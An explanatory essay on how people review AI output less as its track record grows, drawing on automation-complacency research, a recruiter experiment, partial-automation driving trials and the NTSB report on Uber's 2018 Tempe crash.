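# How a good AI track record loosens human review

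## What does it mean for human review to loosen after AI success?

Organizations that use AI systems usually have people review at least some of the output. A claims handler reads a letter before it goes to a policyholder, or a loan officer rechecks a credit decision. Human review here means that a person examines an AI output, before or after it is used, and can change or reject it. As a system builds a track record, which is the history of its outputs and the errors people have found in them, people often check its output less.

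The pattern is older than today's AI. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, an article about AI in banks, points out that aviation, healthcare and the military have long struggled with it, and that NASA researchers were studying it 25 years ago. The pattern is now spreading to ordinary office work through AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own.

### Why people check at all

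The obvious purpose of human review is to catch mistakes while there is still time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives most weight to oversight during live operation, because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) also treats oversight as meaningful only where the person's involvement improves the decisions, not where it is a procedural formality.

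Some organizations also have a legal duty to check AI's work. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the high-risk duties will apply to many systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. In the United States, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a Georgia law that bars health insurers from using AI to issue an adverse decision unless a licensed healthcare provider has reviewed and approved it. Legislatures can require human review much more easily than they can specify how careful it must be.

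Review catches errors, and it is also the main way an organization learns how often its AI makes them. When the organization cuts review, it loses some protection against errors and some of its ability to notice that more are getting through.

### Ten thousand letters a month

Suppose an insurer's AI system drafts 10,000 letters a month to policyholders, and 100 of them are wrong before anyone checks them. The error rate, *q*, is therefore 1%. A reviewer who reads a wrong letter notices the error 80% of the time, so the detection rate, *d*, is 80%. If reviewers read every letter, they find 80 of the errors, and 20 wrong letters go out. Each of those 20 is an escaped error, which is a wrong output that reviewers miss or never read and that somebody then uses.

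The figures are invented, but the setting is realistic. Fortune (2025) reported that generative AI helps to strip jargon from the 50,000 messages that Allstate, a large US insurer, sends to customers each day. InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says* reported the chief information officer's remark that a claims agent still looks at the messages "just to make sure they're accurate" but no longer writes them. Allstate then disputed its executive's account. According to the company's correction, printed in Futurism (2025), employees are responsible for drafting and sending all customer emails. It remains unclear from these accounts how closely anyone reads the messages.

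### What can loosen

Three separate things can give way, and they do not have to move together.

The sampling rate is the share of outputs that a person examines at all. The insurer in the example starts at 100%. If it drops to 20%, 8,000 letters a month go out unread, and reviewers can't catch errors in those letters however carefully they read the other 2,000.

Review depth is the time and effort a person puts into each output they examine. Checking a letter properly might mean comparing the draft with the policy's wording, which takes minutes, whereas reading it only for tone and typing errors takes seconds. When depth falls, the detection rate falls too. If hurried reading halves *d* to 40%, reviewers find 40 of the 100 errors and let 60 through, while the insurer can still truthfully report that a person reads every letter.

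A second check is an independent review by another person. If a colleague with the same 80% detection rate reads each letter afresh, that colleague should find 16 of the 20 errors that the first reader missed, leaving 4. This calculation assumes that the two readings are independent. Two reviewers who both skip the policy wording will miss the same errors, and someone who knows that a trusted colleague has already approved a draft may not read it carefully. EU law requires a second check for remote biometric identification systems, which recognize people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The article allows an exception in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

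How much any of this matters depends on the safety margin, the gap between the protection a system has and the least it needs to avoid serious harm. Suppose the insurer's complaints desk can correct up to 50 wrong letters a month before they seriously harm any policyholder. If full and careful review lets 20 wrong letters through each month, the margin is 30, but if hurried review lets 60 through, there is no margin left. A real insurer would rarely know its own limit, which is one reason people can use up a margin without noticing.

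### Three routes to less checking

Human review can loosen when an individual reviewer pays less attention. The reviewer still opens every letter and clicks "approve", but takes in less of it. Patrick Hall, who heads AI at George Washington University's business school, told American Banker that "your brain will tune out" when you check a system every day and find nothing wrong. Expertise offers little protection. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in the same article, argues that experts judge work quickly by its pattern, so they accept a draft with the right structure, a plausible conclusion and a professional tone before they begin any deeper analysis.

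A team's habits can also change without anyone deciding to change them. New staff learn from their colleagues that nobody opens the policy for a routine letter. Or a system that does well gets more work while the number of reviewers stays the same, so they spend less time on each letter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do AI research, argues that the volume of work is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

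Management can also loosen review openly, by having reviewers read only one letter in five or by moving the second reader to other work. Hall expects constant pressure in this direction, because a company that keeps human reviewers has to pay for them as well as for the agents.

These routes leave different traces. A new rule has a date and an author, and an auditor can ask what evidence supported it. A drifting habit may show up in data such as minutes per letter, if anyone collects them. Lapsed attention leaves almost no trace, because the log entry is the same whether someone skimmed a letter or checked it. The routes also reinforce one another. A manager who cuts the sampling rate because the log is clean may be relying on reviewers who stopped reading the letters months before.

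### The loop

The same cycle underlies all three routes. When the AI produces correct outputs, the people around it grow more confident and check less. Because they check less, they find fewer errors, and the lower count looks like further evidence that the system is reliable, which raises their confidence again.

The cycle starts reasonably, since a long run of correct letters is evidence that the system is reliable. Later, though, the error count can fall because reviewers miss more errors, even if the letters are no better. In the insurer's case, *q* can stay at 1% throughout. If reviewers tire and *d* falls from 80% to 40%, the monthly report lists 40 errors instead of 80, and a manager who takes that as an improvement in the AI has a reason to cut review further. The result is over-trust, a belief that the system errs less often than it does.

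Reports from outside can break the loop, but only some errors get reported. A policyholder whose letter wrongly promises cover will find out when the insurer refuses to pay, and will complain. But one whose letter wrongly denies cover may believe it, pay for the repairs and never write again. Wrong denials can therefore continue for years without counting against the AI's track record.

### Complacency and bias in one letter

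Human review of automated systems can fail in two ways that psychologists call automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less closely than its failures warrant, usually after it has been reliable. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) observed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that researchers had mostly treated the two separately, and their own review of the experiments tried to explain both through attention.

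Insurance Journal's *Teach Insurance Teams to Explain AI-Assisted Work to Clients* (2026) opens with a customer who asks whether a policy covers storm damage to a building. An employee has AI draft a reassuring letter in reply. Suppose the building is a detached garage, which the policy excludes, but the letter promises cover.

A complacent reviewer approves the letter after glancing at the first paragraph and never reaches the exclusion, because the last few hundred drafts were fine and the phone is ringing. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones draw attention away from the automated one.

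A reviewer with automation bias may have the policy open on the screen, with the exclusion in view, and still accept the draft's answer, perhaps supposing that the system has access to some amendment to the policy. This can happen with the first letter, before there is any track record, because people also defer to a system that seems more expert than they are. The EDPS adds that reviewers may hold back from overriding a recommendation for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. As an example of automation bias, the EDPS describes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on each suspect but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person signs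 off on it.

The garage letter goes out in both cases, but the two failures probably need different fixes. Having fewer competing tasks would help the complacent reviewer but do little for the one who read the exclusion and deferred to the draft anyway.

### Sound economy or lost margin

The phrase "than its failures warrant" in the definition of complacency implies that there is a right amount of checking, which is not always the maximum. An insurer whose AI has improved should probably review less, because below some error rate a check costs more than the errors it would catch. An observer therefore can't tell whether a reviewer who speeds up is complacent without first working out how much checking the system needed.

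*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to do that for a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and people's monitoring can be compared with the best strategy. In data from earlier experiments, people working with constantly reliable automation monitored in ways that carried higher penalties, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the paper takes as a reason to doubt that complacency explains their poor performance.

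Offices seldom have such a model, and the figures they do have can mislead. When the insurer's reviewers find 40 errors in a month instead of 80, the manager's report doesn't show whether the AI has improved or the reviewers have grown careless. If the AI has improved and *q* has fallen to 0.5%, there were 50 wrong letters, of which careful reviewers caught 40 and missed 10. If the AI is unchanged and the reviewers have grown careless, there were 100 wrong letters and they missed 60.

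Outsiders have even less information about whether review has loosened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that AI agents at Stripe, a payments company, produce more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a week, and that people still review them. It points out that readers cannot tell from that number how thorough the reviews are, how many defects get past them, or whether the human reviewers changed any verdict.

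### The view from a bank

Lenders have long chosen to review only a sample of decisions. ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes how a bank could process every credit card application automatically but have a person step in at set thresholds of affordability or default risk, or check a sample of the algorithm's decisions. Staff also monitor whether approval and refusal rates vary between channels. Here the bank deliberately leaves some decisions unreviewed, and other measurements partly make up for the missing reviews.

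Bankers are less sure of themselves with newer systems. "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should," Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told American Banker. He said the output has become so good that the AI seems to understand things better than the staff do. When Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, asked 230 US banking professionals which human factor most endangered their AI safeguards, 34% chose automation bias and 27% chose misaligned incentives. The survey collected opinions about risk and did not measure how many errors reviewers miss. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the company, thinks the two answers are connected, because people whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI and report that all is well.

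Strict review can be absurd too. Hall imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them, which is slower and probably more expensive than having a person prepare them. Such a bank has good reason to check less. It also has a commercial reason to leave out the 11 hours when it describes how well the agent works.

Some regulators doubt that having people read individual outputs is the right safeguard. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, call it an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They want banks to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as banks would have done before generative AI.

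## Do people check less when a machine is usually right?

In laboratory experiments, people usually do check less, at least when other work competes for their attention. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have put volunteers in simulated cockpits and control rooms with automation that occasionally fails, and counted how many failures they notice. The results show fairly clearly when people miss more failures, but they are weaker evidence that the people who missed one were wrong to look elsewhere.

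### Steady automation in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments in which 40 people flew a simple computer simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how many of these the participants caught. The routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

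After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The constant group included both good and poor automation, so the result doesn't show that people relax more as a machine gets better. One plausible explanation is that people start checking again when they notice a machine getting worse, which never happens with a steady one. It wouldn't happen with an AI system that gets 99% of an insurer's letters right every month, either.

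The other main result limits the first. When monitoring was participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. Trusting the machine apparently does little harm when people have no other task to attend to.

Failures were frequent in these sessions, whereas an office reviewer may go weeks without seeing a serious error. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, another only watched the engine gauges, and a third did a simple visual monitoring task. People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's one failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when monitoring the engine without automation. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in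 the last ten.

People who only watched the gauges did equally well early and late, which fits the 1993 result. But people doing the simple visual task also got worse with time, even though they had no other task to distract them, so monotony alone can apparently reduce attention. Each person either caught the single failure or missed it, so the results can be used to compare groups but provide little information about any one person's detection rate.

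### Practice does little, and seeing failures helps somewhat

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome it. One likely reason is that practice with a machine that works mostly gives people more experience of it working.

Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. This matters for second checks, because two people who both defer to the same draft are not reviewing it independently.

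Training in which people see the machine make mistakes does seem to help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Only some participants saw the aid make occasional wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the necessary information each participant looked up to verify each diagnosis.

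Participants who had seen the aid fail looked up more information, but they still did not verify everything. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least, though some careless checkers avoided the mistake. The sample is small, but the experiment measured checking directly, while the flight simulations inferred it from missed failures. The results don't contradict the 2010 review, since training can reduce a problem without preventing it.

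Researchers disagree more about whether people need competing tasks before they stop checking. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. It also draws on an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that automation bias also occurs in people doing a single task and is more likely when the output is harder to verify.

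That is a problem for office review. A person watching a gauge can see at once that the needle has moved, but a person checking whether a policy covers storm damage to a garage has to find the exclusion, read it and decide whether it applies. The reviewer might defer to the draft even with no other work to do. However, Romeo and Conti use "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably, so their review doesn't show which of the two persists when there is only one task. Both findings could be right if complacency depends on competing work and bias depends on how hard the check is.

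### People miss rare errors even while looking

Even when people keep looking, they can miss a larger share of the errors because there are so few to find.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. No machine was giving advice, so over-trust in a machine can't explain the misses. People who almost never find a target give up on each image sooner and become less willing to say they have seen one.

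Some of the misses may be mistakes in pressing the button. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that people get into a rhythm of pressing "nothing there" and realize a moment too late that something was. When volunteers could correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) reported that the effect persisted despite the chance to correct when the search was harder. An "undo" button for approvals would therefore be easy to add, but it probably wouldn't be enough for a reviewer who has to compare a long letter with a long policy.

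Errors in good AI output are rare by the standards of research on vigilance, which is sustained watching for infrequent signals. Grier (2003) notes that in laboratory studies, typically only 2% to 5% of events are ones people must catch, and that the share in real work may be lower. The insurer's error rate of 1% is below the laboratory range.

A better AI can still leave policyholders better off, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the miss rates for tools in cluttered images also held for wrong letters. If the AI got one in ten of 10,000 letters wrong, reviewers would miss 16% of the 1,000 errors, and 160 wrong letters would go out. If it got one in a hundred wrong, they would miss 30% of the 100 errors, and 30 would go out. *d* would fall from 84% to 70%, but 130 fewer wrong letters would go out.

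The effect also makes trust harder to study. A more reliable machine fails less often, and people may miss a larger share of its failures just because they are rare. An experiment that only compares a good machine with a bad one can't separate the effect of rarity from that of trust. Bahner and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they counted what people looked up, whether or not there was an error to find.

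### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives a simple model in which a better machine can make the final decisions worse. A reviewer can either accept the machine's answer or put in the effort to find out the right answer for certain.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. If the machine is wrong 15% of the time, accepting its answer is worth 0.85 on average and checking is worth 0.9, so the reviewer checks and every decision is right. If the machine improves until it is wrong only 5% of the time, accepting is worth 0.95, so the reviewer stops checking and 5% of decisions are now wrong. The joint decisions get better again only when the machine improves further. In the full model, the machine's predictions are more certain for some candidates than others and the reviewer checks only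 the doubtful ones, but the reasoning is the same. The result depends on the assumption that a reviewer who makes the effort always finds the right answer, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job, judging only whether the candidate was good enough at mathematics, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy. Recruiters judged four applications unaided and eight with their AI, with feedback after each, and then 32 without feedback. The main results come from those 32.

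The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

| AI's stated accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application | Share of AI recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 | n/a |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 53% |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate than recruiters with the worse one. When accuracy is measured only by the decision to interview or not, the gap is one percentage point, which chance could easily produce (p is about 0.5). The evidence is stronger, but still borderline, on a ten-point score that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision. The gap on that score is about 0.2 points, and p is 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the controls.

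The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else. Recruiters with the 85% AI were 1.4 seconds faster than recruiters with no AI, which is within the margin of error. So the worse AI seems to have made people work harder, but the better AI did not clearly make them lazier than they would have been on their own. Recruiters with the worse AI did not open significantly more sections of the applications, so it isn't obvious what they did with the extra time.

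More experienced recruiters seemed to gain more from the 75%-accurate AI and less from the near-perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their readiness to think for themselves, which is useful when the AI is often wrong but wastes effort when it almost never is.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the gap in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also points out that the wording of the instructions differed, as well as the accuracy figures. They described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. Recruiters may have been responding to this wording. If so, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it less favorably.

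The design has a more basic limit for studying track records, because recruiters did not watch one build up over months. They learned how good their AI was from the instructions and eight practice rounds, and got no feedback afterwards. The tables also give overall accuracy rather than *d*, the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that recruiters rejected.

### Experiments with generative AI

Researchers studying how people check text from language models have mostly examined factors other than the AI's track record. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, including one with 160 service employees. Their main variable was accountability, meaning how far people had to answer for monitoring the AI's output. People with little accountability were more complacent and more often confirmed false output. Complex tasks and heavy workloads made this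 worse.

The workload result resembles the findings from the flight simulator, but Le and Kunz define AI complacency as *intentional* neglect of checking. That covers an employee who decides not to check, but not a pilot who misses a gauge while busy with the fuel. Their experiments support making someone accountable for the check, but they are not evidence about track records, which Le and Kunz do not list as a factor.

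The review by Romeo and Conti covers research up to April 2025 but leaves out conference papers and preprints, where much of the work on language models first appears. They report that reliability is the strongest influence on trust, and that a system's first failure can damage trust badly. A more direct test would give people a long run of language-model output, with the first error early for some and late for others, and record how much each person checks throughout. As of late 2026, published experiments of that kind are hard to find. Studies of drivers have followed people for longer, but on a very different task.

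### When is checking less a mistake?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and complacency* that researchers had been misreading their results, because missing a signal does not show that a person was complacent. People can't look at everything at once. Someone watching one gauge that changes every minute and another that changes once an hour should look mostly at the first, and will sometimes be looking away when the second changes. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked, given how often the source fails, how serious a miss would be and what else needed attention, and then show that the person looked less often.

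They also thought the word "complacency" did harm. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes their warning that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The same article describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to drop the label and ask whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. An insurer would want to know which, because a reviewer who does not know that garages are often excluded needs information, while one who knows and approves the letter anyway has accepted the risk.

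The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues does not meet Moray and Inagaki's standard. People with steady automation caught fewer failures than people with changing automation, so better detection was possible in that simulator. But the experiment does not establish how much each extra detection was worth, or how much attention to steering and fuel people should have given up for it. Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment has the same gap. So does the low-prevalence research, because people who stop searching sooner when images are nearly always empty may be using their time sensibly.

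Bahner and colleagues defined in advance everything a participant had to look up to verify a diagnosis, and participants looked up less than that. But complete checking is not always worth the effort, so a participant who checked less could still have made a reasonable choice.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, by Bagheri and Jamieson, takes up the demand most directly by comparing people's monitoring with a calculated best strategy. In their model, that strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. People with highly reliable automation therefore had no good reason to monitor differently, and their less efficient monitoring was a real shortfall, although it shrank with time. This experiment, the only one with an explicit optimum, gives the complacency account only partial support.

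Dell'Acqua knew the right answers, so the recruiters' accuracy can be measured too. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI would have been right about 85% of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time. That result doesn't fit well with the title of Dell'Acqua's paper. Collins argues that the recruiters interfered too often rather than deferring too much, and he would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one altogether. Even recruiters with the near-perfect AI rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and nearly all of those rejections were mistakes.

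That conclusion depends on the reviewers being worse at the task than the machine. Recruiters working alone had only a few facts about each candidate and were right 72% of the time. A claims handler who reads the exclusion in the policy can be nearly certain that the draft is wrong, and has much more to add than the recruiters did.

The right amount of checking also depends on whose interests are counted. In Dell'Acqua's model, the reviewer who stops checking is behaving optimally, because the effort outweighs what the reviewer gains from a few extra correct decisions. An employer who loses money on each wrong decision might want much more checking, and so might the customer who receives the wrong letter.

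## How does supervision change in cars that usually drive themselves well?

Studies of partial automation in cars have followed drivers for weeks at a time, much longer than the flight simulations lasted. Partial automation steers the car within its lane, keeps to a speed the driver has chosen and brakes behind slower traffic. The driver must still watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving).

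The driver is in effect reviewing the car's decisions as it carries them out, and can't put one aside for later as a claims handler can with a letter. At 60 mph, a car covers 440 feet in the five seconds it takes to read a text message.

### Ten drivers in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers for four weeks and filmed them driving. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reported on ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or other electronics, or to take both hands off the wheel.

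The car also had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver. With cruise control alone, drivers were no more disengaged than when they drove manually. Having to steer may keep people more involved than watching a car steer.

The size of the change is less certain than the headlines suggested. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported that drivers became more than twice as likely to disengage over the month. After finding errors in how its analysts had coded the video, IIHS raised that to more than three times and added that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the start. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a later version of the same drivers' data and reported a factor of about 17 for a different comparison. In the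 second half of the month, the odds of driving hands-free were about 17 times higher with Pilot Assist than without it, and about 9.5 times higher than with Pilot Assist in the first half. Hands-free driving went from 0.5% of the time to 6.2%.

### A third group that never started out careful

*Rinse and repeat* compared those ten drivers (group A) with ten more (group B) and another nine (group C). The table gives the share of time drivers spent on distractions, such as using a phone, eating or grooming, while driving over 25 mph on highways. The last column gives the total Pilot Assist driving in the analyzed data.

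| Group | Period | Distracted, driving manually | Distracted, using Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A | Weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | Weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B | Weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | Weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C | Weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B look like a clear example of supervision loosening gradually. At first they were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, as if they were monitoring an unfamiliar machine, but by the second half of the month they were more distracted. The AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* describes an experiment with a similar pattern. Drivers seemed to pay more attention under partial automation than in manual driving, but after about six weeks of practice their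 attention had fallen significantly on undemanding roads.

The small number of hours in the last column is a reason for caution, though. Group A's 18.8% is about 11 minutes of distraction among ten people in about one hour of driving, and group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes. One driver eating for several minutes could change these figures considerably. In group B, the use of electronics fell, and the whole increase came from activities like eating and grooming. The rise in overall distraction was statistically significant for group B but not for group A, whose members also became more distracted when driving manually.

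Group C, which has far more data, shows no gradual loosening. Its drivers were distracted for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist, from the first fortnight to the last. They were only slightly more distracted than the others when driving manually, so they don't seem to have been unusually careless.

One explanation is that group C's drivers loosened their supervision too quickly for the trial to record the change. The researchers had recruited them because they drove a lot on highways, and they averaged two hours of analyzed Pilot Assist driving in the first two weeks, compared with ten minutes in group A. If supervision loosens with time spent watching the system succeed, a group C driver could have had as much of that experience in a day or two as a group A driver had in a month. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan,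 Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, similarly suggests that heavy use on roads where the system performs well may have brought on the distraction sooner.

But group C was also introduced to the car differently. The training for groups A and B stressed the system's limits, while group C's stressed its benefits, and a researcher demonstrated the system before the volunteer took the wheel. These drivers may have trusted the system before they had seen how it performed for them, much as Dell'Acqua's recruiters learned how good their AI was mainly from the instructions. Volvo had also updated the software twice by then, improving the steering and making the warnings more insistent. Because of these differences between groups, the trial can't separate the causes. Reagan says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024)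 that the team could not be sure the software explained any of the differences.

Under either explanation, an organization could miss loosened review if it only compares reviewers with their own past. That comparison would show no problem in Group C, whose drivers were about as attentive in week four as in week one. The problem only shows up when they are compared with people driving manually. An insurer would need a similar outside standard, such as how reviewers read letters that a colleague wrote.

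### Learning what the monitor wants

Car makers know that drivers stop watching, and most partial automation systems are designed to monitor drivers and detect it. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to this monitoring by following 14 drivers, all new to partial automation, for a month in a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system.

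At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the driver's slight turns of the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a small picture of hands on a wheel, with a message and a flashing blue light. A driver who ignored this for about 15 seconds heard a beep, and then more insistent sounds. Finally, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 alerts. Between the first and fourth weeks, alerts that ended at the first reminder rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that escalated fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles.

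The figures suggest that drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before anything unpleasant happened, and then nudged the wheel in time. If their attentiveness had simply changed, both rates should have moved in the same direction, down with more attention or up with less. The video supports this interpretation. In the seconds around these brief alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. Drivers also looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving.

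About half of the alerts came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. These were false alarms in a sense, and they could have taught people to ignore the first reminder, but they don't explain the increase. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week but only 43% in the fourth. By a rough calculation, the rate of first reminders given to drivers with both hands off the wheel more than tripled.

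There is less evidence on escalation, because only 72 alerts escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and 12 of the 16 lockouts involved the same driver. The researchers also coded behavior only around the alerts, so they did not measure how attentive drivers were during the rest of the drive.

It is hard to say whether the drivers ended up less safe. IIHS notes that long lapses of attention raise crash risk more than short ones, and the reminders did shorten lapses. But if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them may not help much. Mueller takes the results as proof that escalating alerts can change behavior, and argues that designers should use them to encourage something closer to actual attention.

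An office can make the same mistake. If an insurer requires reviewers to keep each letter open for 30 seconds, they will probably do so, but they may not read it carefully.

### The second person in the Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was supposed to drive its route without help, but a human operator sat at the wheel to catch its mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the conduct of both the operator and the company in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

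Uber used to put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual the car did. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It had installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking, and it told investigators that the change let it put more test cars on the road.

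Uber's stated reasons for removing the second operator did not include the system's good record, so Tempe is not a clean example of success leading to less checking. It looks more like the insurer that gives its AI more letters without hiring more reviewers. The person in the passenger seat was only a partial second check, since that job was mainly to take notes, but they could also have spotted a hazard. The NTSB points out that a colleague in the next seat would also have reminded the driver to do the job. Working alone, the driver had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

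The operator in the crash had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward it. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the section of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

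The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed the label, so it never predicted that she was crossing. When it detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, it was designed to delay emergency braking for a full second so that the operator could respond. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Without these protections, safety depended mostly on the operator.

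The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. The agency called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency." That is debatable, since someone who starts a television show before setting off has decided not to watch the road, and Moray and Inagaki might say that calling this complacency explains little. But the decision was easier to make in a car she had seen handle the route dozens of times, with nobody in the next seat.

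The board's criticism of Uber is harder to dispute. Every test car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so it knew this happened. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's video before the crash. She had no reprimands and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, but without video review, that record didn't show that she watched the road.

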